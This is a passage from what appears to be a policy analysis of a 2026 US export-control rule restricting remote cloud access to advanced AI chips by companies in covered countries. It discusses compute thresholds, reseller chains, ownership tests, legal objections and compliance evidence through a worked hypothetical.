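| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

INF Tech's 32 racks in Jakarta come to about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold. The 10,000 B300s that Datasection ordered for its customer in Sydney come to 540 million, or 45 times the threshold.

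The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included an exception for small orders that would have let a single recipient receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips per calendar year, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s, more than twice the new threshold. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the old allowance limited shipments over a year and the new threshold applies to the capacity that users can reach.

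The threshold is also low compared with the computing power needed to train the most advanced models. At 40 percent of peak speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. But BIS wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, and trained models can run on far fewer chips.

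A low threshold also makes it harder to avoid the rule by splitting up a large rental. A Chinese developer could still rent 700 H100s from each of 20 unconnected data centers without any of them crossing the threshold. Those 14,000 chips would be useful for serving many customers but awkward to use for a single training run.

TPP measures speed and does not account for how long the chips are used. A data center that rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company therefore appears to exceed the threshold whether the rental lasts one afternoon or three years. The measure is harder to apply to a shared cloud, where a customer's work may move between machines and the provider has to determine which chips that customer has access to.

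### Linked data centers and several customers

The rule adds up the compute that covered-country companies can use across "linked data centers", so an operator can't stay below the threshold by dividing a cluster between two buildings. Linked data centers are sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system, whether their links are physical or digital. If an operator gave a Chinese company access to 400 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Japan and ran them as one pool, it would exceed the threshold.

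The rule is less clear about how to treat several customers in one data center. Suppose two unrelated Chinese startups each rent 400 H100s. Each has about 6.3 million TPP, and together they have 12.7 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds that the rule doesn't clearly settle whether operators must combine the two amounts. Since the license requirement refers to access by "companies" in the plural, a cautious operator would combine them.

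If operators don't have to combine customers, ownership matters again. One person could set up two companies in Shanghai and rent 400 H100s through each, and the operator would have to find the common owner to know that they were one customer. Combining all covered-country customers avoids this problem because who owns each company then makes no difference.

### Resellers and models made for someone else

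Section 744.24 covers both direct and indirect access. If a Malaysian data center rents 1,000 H100s to a Singaporean reseller, which rents them to a company in Beijing, the data center is providing compute to the Beijing company through an intermediary. Under the 2024 proposal for cloud providers, the duty to check customers would have ended at the second consecutive foreign reseller. Section 744.24 has no such limit, so adding a third or fourth reseller does not change whether the use is restricted. However, each extra reseller makes the chip supplier less likely to know about the use.

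The words "to or for" also cover some companies that never log in. BIS explains in the preamble that the restriction applies when a customer from outside the covered countries uses the compute to train models for a covered-country company, helps train them, or provides models to such a company. A developer therefore can't avoid the restriction by training a commissioned model and handing over the weights.

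Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that the word "providing" might be read broadly. Suppose a French developer rents 1,000 H100s in Japan and licenses one of its models to a Chinese carmaker. Read literally, the preamble could require the Japanese data center to get a license, even if the carmaker is one of hundreds of clients and the developer trained the model elsewhere. That would be odd, because BIS abolished the AI Diffusion Rule's direct control on exporting model weights in the same rule.

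### When the customer changes later

The headquarters test normally applies when someone ships a chip or transfers it to a new owner. Section 744.24 also treats a change from a permitted use to a restricted one as a transfer within the country, even if the chip stays in the same rack. Whoever makes the change, such as the data center's owner or operator, then needs a license, even if they took no part in importing the chips.

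Suppose an AI startup in Tokyo rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia for its own work and later sub-leases them to a developer in Shanghai. The original sale of the chips was lawful, but the new use needs a license. Whether the data center finds out depends on its contract with the startup, because its own logs may show the same account running the same number of machines as before.

A supplier that ships chips without a license must tell the recipient about this restriction, according to National Law Review. It must also tell the recipient to follow BIS's guidance on checking customers. These notices help enforcement because a data center that has received one can hardly claim later that it did not know about the rule.

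### Recommender systems and existing customers

A data center needs no license under section 744.24 if it provides the compute exclusively for a "commercial recommender system" and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. Online stores and social media companies use these systems to rank products, posts and videos. BIS considers them less of a security threat than other advanced AI. The exclusion doesn't cover a system that generates text, images, audio, video or software, even if it also makes recommendations.

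This exclusion depends on what the chips are doing, which providers often can't see. The accelerators that rank videos can also train a language model, and a provider that leases out bare-metal servers would normally have to rely on the tenant to say what software is running. A Chinese social media group that also develops AI models would have an obvious reason to describe a cluster as a recommender system, and BIS would need more than the provider's report to know whether that was true.

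Data centers that were providing a "significant volume" of compute to covered-country customers before the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that filing an application by that date isn't enough. The operator must hold the license by then, so whether it can keep serving these customers depends partly on how fast BIS processes the application.

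The section doesn't define "significant volume". A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests it probably means more than 12 million TPP, to match the license requirement. WilmerHale adds that BIS doesn't identify which existing prohibition an operator would break by continuing to serve the same customer with the same chips. The stated penalty for missing the deadline is "future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to a company that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips, but less serious to one that has already bought all the hardware it wants.

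### What a supplier has to find out

To show under Note 3 to section 744.24 that it did not know about a restricted use, a supplier must get enough information about the data center's know-your-customer checks and be able to pass it on. Those checks should cover whether any customer is under the "direct or indirect ownership or control" of people or companies in the covered countries. A chip seller therefore has to look beyond its buyer to the buyer's customers and those customers' owners.

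If a data center refuses to answer or can't, BIS treats this as a red flag. Unless the supplier resolves it before shipping, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a restricted use. Under Note 3, a refusal to provide information is enough by itself to raise a red flag. This is stricter than Red Flag 29 in the suspended Affiliates Rule, which applies only to a seller that already knows of a listed owner.

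The supplier needs information about the data center's checks, which may be less than a full customer list. A data center might prefer to describe its procedures and summarize the results, because its customers' names are valuable to competitors. That could satisfy an honest supplier without identifying the customers. National Law Review interprets the note more strictly, as requiring the supplier to collect the customer screening itself and be able to give it to BIS.

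The law firms' summaries of Note 3 give neither a definition of control nor a minimum percentage for ownership. Without a minimum, almost any shareholding could count. If a Chinese bank held 0.1 percent of a large European software company, that stake would be "ownership" in the ordinary sense. Data centers may use the 25 percent threshold from anti-money-laundering rules or the 50 percent threshold from sanctions law, although nothing suggests that BIS would accept either.

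The inquiry into owners is also wider than the license requirement. Section 744.24 requires a license only when the users are covered-country companies, but the inquiry under Note 3 also covers individual owners, identified by location rather than citizenship. The checks would therefore identify an American living in Shanghai who owned a Singaporean cloud customer, but not a Chinese citizen living in Singapore who owned one. Even after finding the American, the supplier wouldn't know whether it needed a license, because the customer might still have its headquarters in Singapore and no Chinese parent.

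BIS widened the inquiry to stop companies from evading the controls through restructurings and spinoffs, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). For example, a Beijing developer could turn its foreign business into a separate Singaporean company owned by the same founders, and a search for a parent company would find nothing. On this view, a Chinese owner is a reason to investigate where the company is really run, and a supplier needs a license only if that company is run from a covered country.

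Holland & Knight thinks the note may go further and widen "ultimate parent" to include whoever controls the customer. Jones Day treats ownership or control from a covered country as part of the license requirement. If either firm is right, a Singaporean company owned by someone in Shanghai is a restricted user. Otherwise, the supplier can ship to the data center after investigating. BIS could settle this by defining "control" and "ultimate parent" in the final rule. Until then, many suppliers will probably refuse doubtful sales.

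An ownership check on a reseller doesn't cover its tenants, so the data center operator also has to ask whom its customers serve. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators to renegotiate contracts to get this information, and their customers may have to change their own terms of service in turn.

### The older rule and the primary user

BIS also used the preamble to reinterpret section 744.23, which contains the headquarters test that BIS adopted in October 2023. That section requires a license to export advanced chips "for an entity" that is a covered-country company. Many companies had understood this to mean the company that bought or received the chips. BIS now maintains that it has always covered shipments made on such a company's behalf, and gives two examples:

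- The covered-country company was the purchaser, directly or indirectly.
- It was the "exclusive or primary" remote end user, with more than 50 percent of the data center's total compute.

The second example depends on use rather than ownership. A Chinese tenant that uses 60 percent of a data center business's compute is the primary user, even if it owns no shares in the business. A Chinese company that owns 60 percent of the business but uses none of its chips isn't the primary user, although it might be the ultimate parent. This use threshold is the first percentage in this set of rules that applies directly to a tenant's use of a provider's chips.

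The older section has no minimum amount of compute, so the two sections can give different results. In these examples a supplier ships H100s to a data center and knows that one Chinese company will use some of them:

| Chips in the data center | Chips the Chinese company uses | Share of compute | License under 744.23? | License under 744.24? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | 60% | Yes | No (4.7 million TPP) |
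| 2,000 | 600 | 30% | No | No (9.5 million TPP) |
| 2,000 | 1,200 | 60% | Yes | Yes (19.0 million TPP) |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | No | Yes (15.8 million TPP) |

BIS normally refuses license applications under the headquarters test but reviews those under section 744.24 case by case. The supplier of the 500-chip data center could therefore find it harder to get a license than the supplier of the 10,000-chip one, even though the Chinese tenant of the smaller center would have less than a third as much compute. The recommender exclusion is part of section 744.24, so it may not help a Chinese online store that uses most of a small data center.

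The 50 percent test also leaves open whether "total compute" means the chips a customer has reserved or the hours it uses them. A tenant that reserves 40 percent of the chips and runs them day and night could account for most of the work done in a half-empty data center. A test based on reserved capacity is easier to apply, because a supplier has to decide whether it needs a license before anyone has used the chips.

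Nvidia's reported demand that partners sell 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese customers looks designed to keep Chinese users below this line, but it would work only if partners applied it to each data center. It would not address section 744.24, because even 10 percent of a large data center can exceed 12 million TPP.

BIS's first example covers whoever pays for the chips. BIS could argue that Apex, the Alibaba unit whose deposit may have paid for much of Megaspeed's hardware, was an indirect purchaser. But BIS would need a way to distinguish a customer that buys chips through someone else from one that pays in advance to rent them.

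### Whether the older rule already covered rental

If BIS's reading is right, some well-known leases may have been illegal from the beginning. BIS could argue, for example, that Aivres exported the racks to Jakarta for INF, because Aivres had lined up INF as the customer before the sale. BIS now advises companies that violated section 744.23 to report themselves.

National Law Review's article on the rule mocks the idea that BIS had banned this business in 2023 without anyone noticing. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable". Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says more mildly that the earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" remote access.

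The companies' best evidence is BIS's own advice. As WilmerHale recounts, BIS had told cloud companies that providing computational capacity was not subject to the export regulations, because the provider doesn't ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. BIS could reply that its advice concerned the service, while section 744.23 applies to the earlier shipment of chips to the data center. That distinction makes sense, but a company that had read the advice could reasonably have missed it.

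BIS's May 2025 guidance also suggests that not every shipment for a majority Chinese user needed a license at the time. In it, BIS warned about training models for foreign military or weapons purposes, which it would have had little need to single out if all such shipments already required a license. BIS also told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review. For comparison, 758 H100s with their servers and cooling need only about 1 megawatt.

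In its guidance of May 31, BIS (2026) let "bona fide" operators keep using their chips but did not mention tenants with more than half of the compute. An operator could fairly have concluded that its existing business was safe, and then learned less than six months later that its supplier might have broken the law.

BIS's reading is most convincing when a provider equips a data center for one known Chinese tenant, because the supplier could naturally be said to have shipped those chips for that tenant. It is much less convincing if the provider bought the chips for general use and a Chinese customer later took 51 percent of them. The 2023 requirement depended on what the exporter knew, so a supplier with no reason to expect such a tenant should have a good defense.

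### The five-country license and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS also added a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. The requirement applies regardless of who will use the chips, so a supplier needs a license to ship to a locally owned reseller in Malaysia even if the reseller has no Chinese customers. BIS can therefore ask about the reseller's owners and tenants before the chips arrive, instead of relying on the supplier to recognize a problem.

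The requirement doesn't apply if the company receiving or using the chips has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. In that case, the supplier must send BIS monthly reports on its transactions, including the parties to each one, their ultimate parents, the number of chips and their TPP. These reports could help BIS notice a reseller that is growing unusually fast. They don't cover the recipient's cloud customers unless those customers count as end users, and BIS has historically treated the company that receives a chip as its end user.

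Section 744.24 has no exception for American operators. A US cloud company that rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to a Chinese customer can therefore avoid the country-based license but still needs a license for the customer's use of the chips.

The rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had never enforced. BIS removed the worldwide license requirement, the country tiers, the exception for small orders, the control on model weights, and the special authorization for data centers. It kept the rule that brings foreign-made chips under US control worldwide, without which much of section 744.24 would have little effect.

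### Objections to the rule

#### Legal authority

WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the power to impose every part of the rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control exports, reexports and transfers of goods, software and technology. A Malaysian company that rents out chips in Malaysia sends none of these to its customer. By requiring a license for the rental, BIS may be regulating a service that a foreign company provides abroad.

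The Remote Access Security Act would explicitly give BIS this power, letting it restrict foreign adversaries' access to technologies such as AI chips through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it hasn't become law. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the bill and that Congress described it as an expansion of BIS's authority. Both facts suggest that BIS didn't already have the power.

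That argument has some force but doesn't settle the question, because agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power they believe they have. BIS presents the new control as a "logical extension" of the headquarters test and ties it to the movement or use of a chip. This reasoning works well for new shipments, since BIS has long required licenses based on what a buyer will do with the goods. It is less convincing when the chips have been in Malaysia for two years and only the tenant changes.

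#### The burden on suppliers

A chip supplier has a contract with the data center but usually not with its tenants, and it can't inspect the tenants' share registers. The further down the chain the restricted user is, the more the supplier depends on other companies' checks. Holland & Knight expects a significant new compliance burden for everyone from chip designers to cloud providers.

BIS has a reasonable answer to part of this. Until now, a supplier that asked fewer questions was less likely to learn something that would stop a sale, and a data center could help by keeping quiet, but the presumption in Note 3 reverses this incentive. Nvidia and the large server makers also have leverage, because a data center that refuses to answer can't easily get equivalent chips elsewhere. Smaller distributors have less leverage and fewer lawyers, so the burden will probably be heaviest for them.

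The presumption can't do much about false answers. If a data center provides a false file that lists every tenant as Singaporean and includes a passport for every owner, the supplier may have no warning sign to resolve. The supplier would then be in a much better legal position than if the data center had said nothing, although it would know no more about who was using the chips.

#### Data centers in the United States

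A Chinese company can still rent any number of chips in Texas or Virginia without triggering section 744.24. National Law Review explains that chips installed in the United States haven't been exported, and that transfers under the regulations take place within a foreign country. A provider could therefore need a license to rent the company 758 H100s in Japan but not to rent it 75,800 in Texas.

The license requirement leaves out domestic rentals, seemingly more because of how export law works than because American data centers were judged safe. US authorities can subpoena a provider in Texas more easily than one in Malaysia, which helps if they already suspect a customer. Extending the requirement to domestic rentals would also raise harder questions about BIS's legal authority, because nothing would leave the country.

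### The first weeks

Nvidia reportedly halted server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, which is more than the rule requires. The rule does not ban sales to those countries outright, and suppliers can apply for a license. Stopping all shipments is simpler than working out which data centers have restricted tenants, but it cuts off local companies with no connection to China.

Law firms are advising data centers to measure how much compute they provide to covered-country companies and to review their contracts before the February deadline. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that serve these customers from the rest. It also expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be important topics in public comments.

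BIS plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule, and its possible responses include import restrictions and new license requirements for chips. Malaysia and Singapore could reduce their risk of facing these measures by helping to identify the tenants of their data centers, but neither government can find those tenants in a register of company owners.

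## One reseller chain tested under each rule

The rules treat the same chips very differently, which is easiest to see by applying them all to one hypothetical chain of companies.

A fund managed in London owns 1,000 H100s, and no investor holds more than 5 percent of the fund. A Malaysian operator runs the chips in a data center that contains no other accelerators and has no links to other sites. A Singapore reseller rents all 1,000 from the operator. Dina, a Singaporean who lives in Singapore, owns the whole reseller, but a loan from an AI company in Shanghai finances it. The reseller sub-leases 800 chips to the Shanghai company and rents the other 200 to local firms.

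We assume for now that no company in the chain is on a US list and that the loan gives the lender no say in running the reseller. We also assume that the server maker supplying the fund knows about the sub-lease before it ships the chips, although in practice it might not.

### What each test finds

The reseller's bank runs the 25 percent search and correctly identifies Dina, who owns 100 percent of the reseller and isn't acting for anyone else. The Shanghai company is only a lender and a customer, so the bank has no reason to record its owners as beneficial owners of the reseller.

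The fund's bank finds no investor with a stake close to 25 percent. It then looks for someone who controls the fund in another way, such as the person who controls the management firm. If it finds nobody, it records a senior manager as the fallback controller. That manager works in London, three contracts away from the Shanghai company, and may never have heard of it.

The 50 percent rule identifies no one in this chain because it starts from listed names, and none of these companies is listed. The law firm Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) recommends screening software for complying with the BIS version, but every company here would pass a search of the lists. Even if BIS listed the Shanghai company tomorrow, the rule wouldn't cover the reseller, because the Shanghai company owns none of its shares. The rule could cover the reseller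 if the loan were convertible into shares and the lender took half of the reseller's shares. The suspended BIS version could also still change. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that BIS put off considering the public's comments until later rulemaking.

A server maker that applies the ultimate-parent test to the fund, the operator and the reseller finds no covered-country company, at least if BIS treats the fund as based where its managers work. The reseller has no parent company. The test would identify the Shanghai company, but only if the server maker applied it to the reseller's customers.

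The two compute tests start with those customers. The Shanghai company uses 800 of the data center's 1,000 chips, or 80 percent, so it is the primary user. Its chips also exceed the threshold of 12 million TPP:

*800 × 15,832 = 12,665,600 TPP*

| Test | Applied to | Party identified | License needed under this test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent search | Reseller | Dina | Not a license test |
| 25 percent search | Fund | Nobody through ownership | Not a license test |
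| Senior-manager fallback | Fund | A manager in London | Not a license test |
| 50 percent rule | All four companies | Nobody | No |
| Ultimate-parent test | Fund, operator and reseller | No covered-country company | No |
| Primary-user test (over 50 percent) | Users of the data center | Shanghai company, with 80 percent | Yes, normally refused |
| TPP threshold (over 12 million) | Users of the data center | Shanghai company, with 12.7 million | Yes, reviewed case by case |

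The server maker would also need a license simply because the chips are going to Malaysia, unless an exception applied. If the data center were in Japan, the server maker would need a license only under the two compute tests.

BIS has another argument under its older rule, which it says also covers a Chinese company that buys chips indirectly. The argument is weak here because the fund bought the chips with its investors' money and the loan only helps the reseller pay rent. It would be stronger if the reseller had passed the loan to the fund as a deposit and the fund had used it to buy the chips.

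This chain could pass or fail Nvidia's reported limit on its partners' Chinese business, depending on whom Nvidia counts as the customer. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, says the limit requires 51 percent of revenue to come from outside China. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026) describes it as a share of services, and adds that Nvidia's staff communicated the requirement verbally and that it covers only new contracts. The operator's only customer is Singaporean, so its accounts would show no Chinese revenue. If Nvidia counts the companies that use the chips, the Chinese share is 80 percent. Nvidia has published no written version that would show which method it uses.

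### When the two compute tests disagree

If the Shanghai company uses 700 of the 1,000 H100s, it is still the primary user, with 70 percent of the chips, but its 11.1 million TPP is below the threshold. If the data center instead has 5,000 H100s and the company uses 900, it exceeds the threshold with 14.2 million TPP but is not the primary user, because it uses only 18 percent of the chips.

Which line a growing tenant crosses first depends on the size of the data center. The two lines meet where half of the chips add up to 12 million TPP:

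*Number of chips = 2 × 12,000,000 ÷ TPP per chip*

In a data center with about 1,516 H100s, a tenant would become the primary user and reach 12 million TPP at the same point. In a smaller data center, the tenant becomes the primary user first, and in a larger one it exceeds 12 million TPP first. With B300s, the two thresholds coincide in a data center with only about 444 chips, so a compliance team needs to know the chip model as well as the number of chips. If the fund replaced its H100s with the same number of B300s, the Shanghai company's 700 chips would come to 37.8 million TPP, more than three times the 12 million threshold.

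The team also needs to calculate the percentage from the data center's total computing capacity, because BIS refers to that capacity and not the reseller's. If a reseller rented 1,000 of the data center's 5,000 chips and passed 900 to the Shanghai company, that company would use 90 percent of the reseller's capacity but only 18 percent of the data center's.

The loan could determine the result in the 700-chip case, even though the test measures compute, if the contract lets the Shanghai company choose the reseller's managers and approve its budget. Jones Day reads the TPP rule as covering users under Chinese control. On that reading, the reseller would itself be a restricted user, and all 1,000 chips it rents could count, for a total of 15.8 million TPP. If only headquarters and parent companies matter, the total stays at 11.1 million.

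All these results assume that the server maker knew about the sub-lease before shipping. If the reseller signs the sub-lease a year after shipping, the change of use may need a license. On WilmerHale's reading, the duty to get that license could fall on the fund that owns the chips, the operator that houses them, or the reseller that chose the tenant. The fund and the operator therefore have good reason to require the reseller to get their consent before any sub-lease.

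### Evidence for each link

Singapore's public company records would show Dina as the reseller's shareholder, and the government's register of controllers should list her too. Checking this link intrudes little on privacy, since it involves one person's name, address and identity documents. Collecting the names of the fund's investors would expose many more people's finances. It would add little, because none of them chooses who uses the chips.

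The reseller and the Shanghai company both have the loan contract, and the reseller's bank may have a copy. An investigator would check whether the contract gives the lender any power over the reseller's managers, budget or customers, and what happens if the reseller can't repay. The interest rate and the reseller's profit forecasts are trade secrets that are usually irrelevant to control, so the reseller could black them out for a first review.

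Banks have a reason to read such contracts. US rules restrict the financing of transactions that break export controls, and BIS warned financial institutions about this in October 2024, according to Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025). A bank that checks only Dina's passport would miss the most important fact about this reseller, which is who is lending to it and why.

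The sub-lease is the most useful document because it names the Shanghai company and gives the number of chips. Only the reseller and the Shanghai company are sure to have it. The fund has its contract with the operator, and the operator has its contract with the reseller, so either could hand over its complete file without revealing the Shanghai company.

The reseller has a legitimate reason to keep the sub-lease private, because an operator that knows who the customer is can offer the same chips directly at a lower price. NowNaw agreed to pay Datasection $35 million to leave one order in their chain, which gives some idea of what a single customer relationship can be worth.

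Payment records can show that a tenant is missing from the reseller's customer list. Suppose every company in the chain pays $2 per chip-hour. The reseller owes the operator about $17.5 million a year for 1,000 chips, while its local customers pay $3.5 million for 200. If the reseller claims to have no other customers, the remaining $14 million must come from another source, possibly an unlisted tenant.

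The loan makes these payments harder to interpret. A transfer from Shanghai could be rent or part of the loan, and the companies might deduct rent from what the reseller owes instead of sending it. The bank or an auditor would need to compare the account statements with the loan balance and the sub-lease. The operator shouldn't do this, because it would see the reseller's margins and the prices its other customers pay.

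Administrator accounts are better evidence of who uses the machines from day to day. If employees of the Shanghai company can install software on 800 of them and create accounts for other people, the company has practical control of those chips. Under a bare-metal lease, the account records may be on the tenant's own systems. The records can contain employees' names, locations and working hours. An investigator can often start with each account holder's employer and access rights, and ask for names only if something doesn't match.

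Usage logs are the best evidence of quantity, since the operator meters the machines and can check the hours against their electricity use. They don't normally name the company behind a reseller's account, although other technical records sometimes do. The Vanguard USA's article on Nvidia's limit mentions an October 2026 report that linked 32 B300s to China Telecom through an exposed monitoring tool. Detailed logs are commercially sensitive even without names, because a rival could work out when a developer started a large training run and how long it lasted. Monthly totals would be enough to apply the TPP threshold and reveal much less.

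If the Shanghai company claimed the exclusion for commercial recommender systems, someone would have to find out what the chips are computing, which is the most intrusive check. Records of hours and payments can't show this, so the check would involve examining the software and possibly the data, which may be the tenant's most valuable secrets. An independent inspector could do this under a confidentiality agreement and report only whether the system qualifies, without showing the code to the operator or the server maker.

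### Passing the duty down the chain

BIS had already suggested some of this evidence in May 2025. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, BIS's recommendations included a certificate from the end user describing the intended use and a written attestation from the data center. BIS also advised suppliers to verify the attestation independently if possible, and to check when the customer was formed, where it is based and whether the data center could run the equipment.

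In the invented chain, these checks might confirm that the Malaysian data center is real but miss the tenant. The operator could truthfully state that its only customer is a Singaporean company owned by a Singaporean. Legal 500 suggests asking who the contractual customer is and who ultimately benefits from the computing. Better still, the operator could be required to report how many chips each company uses, including its customers' customers. It would then have to get that information from the reseller.

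The presumption in the November 2026 rule already gives the operator a reason to ask. The fund could put a reporting duty in its contract with the operator and require the operator to put the same duty in its contract with the reseller. The reseller would then have to do the same with the Shanghai company, which may have customers of its own. Unlike the 2024 US proposal for cloud providers, this duty wouldn't end at the second foreign reseller.

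The reseller could give an independent auditor the full customer list and tell the operator only how many chips covered-country companies use. BIS similarly lets companies commenting on the rule mark confidential passages and file a separate public version. It might not accept the auditor arrangement for customer checks if National Law Review is right that the server maker must hold the screening records itself. In that case, BIS could better protect trade secrets by letting an auditor hold the names and release them on request.

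An auditor could check the reseller's list against the operator's meter, much as Avellar and Grunewald propose comparing reported use with billed hours. Over 30 days, 1,000 chips provide 720,000 chip-hours, of which the Shanghai company should account for 576,000 and the local firms for 144,000. If the reseller's list shows only 444,000, the auditor has to trace the other 276,000, equal to about 383 chips running all month.

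The totals could match even if the names were wrong, since the reseller could attribute Shanghai's hours to a local company. The auditor could test this by comparing a few customers' payments and administrator accounts with the hours on the list. Records from the bank, the operator and the tenant are harder to falsify together than a single attestation from the reseller.

Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that the country's data centers would have to report their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The reports should help the government notice if chips disappear, because 1,000 H100s with their servers and cooling need roughly 1.3 megawatts, and power use would fall if someone removed them. But the reports wouldn't show whether a local startup or the Shanghai company was using the chips, since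 their power use could look much the same.

The monthly reports that BIS requires for some American-owned recipients go further, because they must name any additional end users, according to National Law Review. If the fund's managers were in New York instead of London, the server maker might have to file these reports on the fund, but it is doubtful whether the Shanghai company would be listed as an end user. A separate entry for remote users would remove that doubt, though the server maker would still have to get the name from the reseller.

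Requiring all this evidence for every small rental would be excessive. An operator could first ask each reseller only how many chips covered-country companies use, and request contracts and access records only when the total nears either compute threshold. If the Shanghai company used 20 of the 1,000 chips, the reseller could withhold the company's name from the operator. If it used 700, the auditor would need to see the loan contract as well as the sub-lease.
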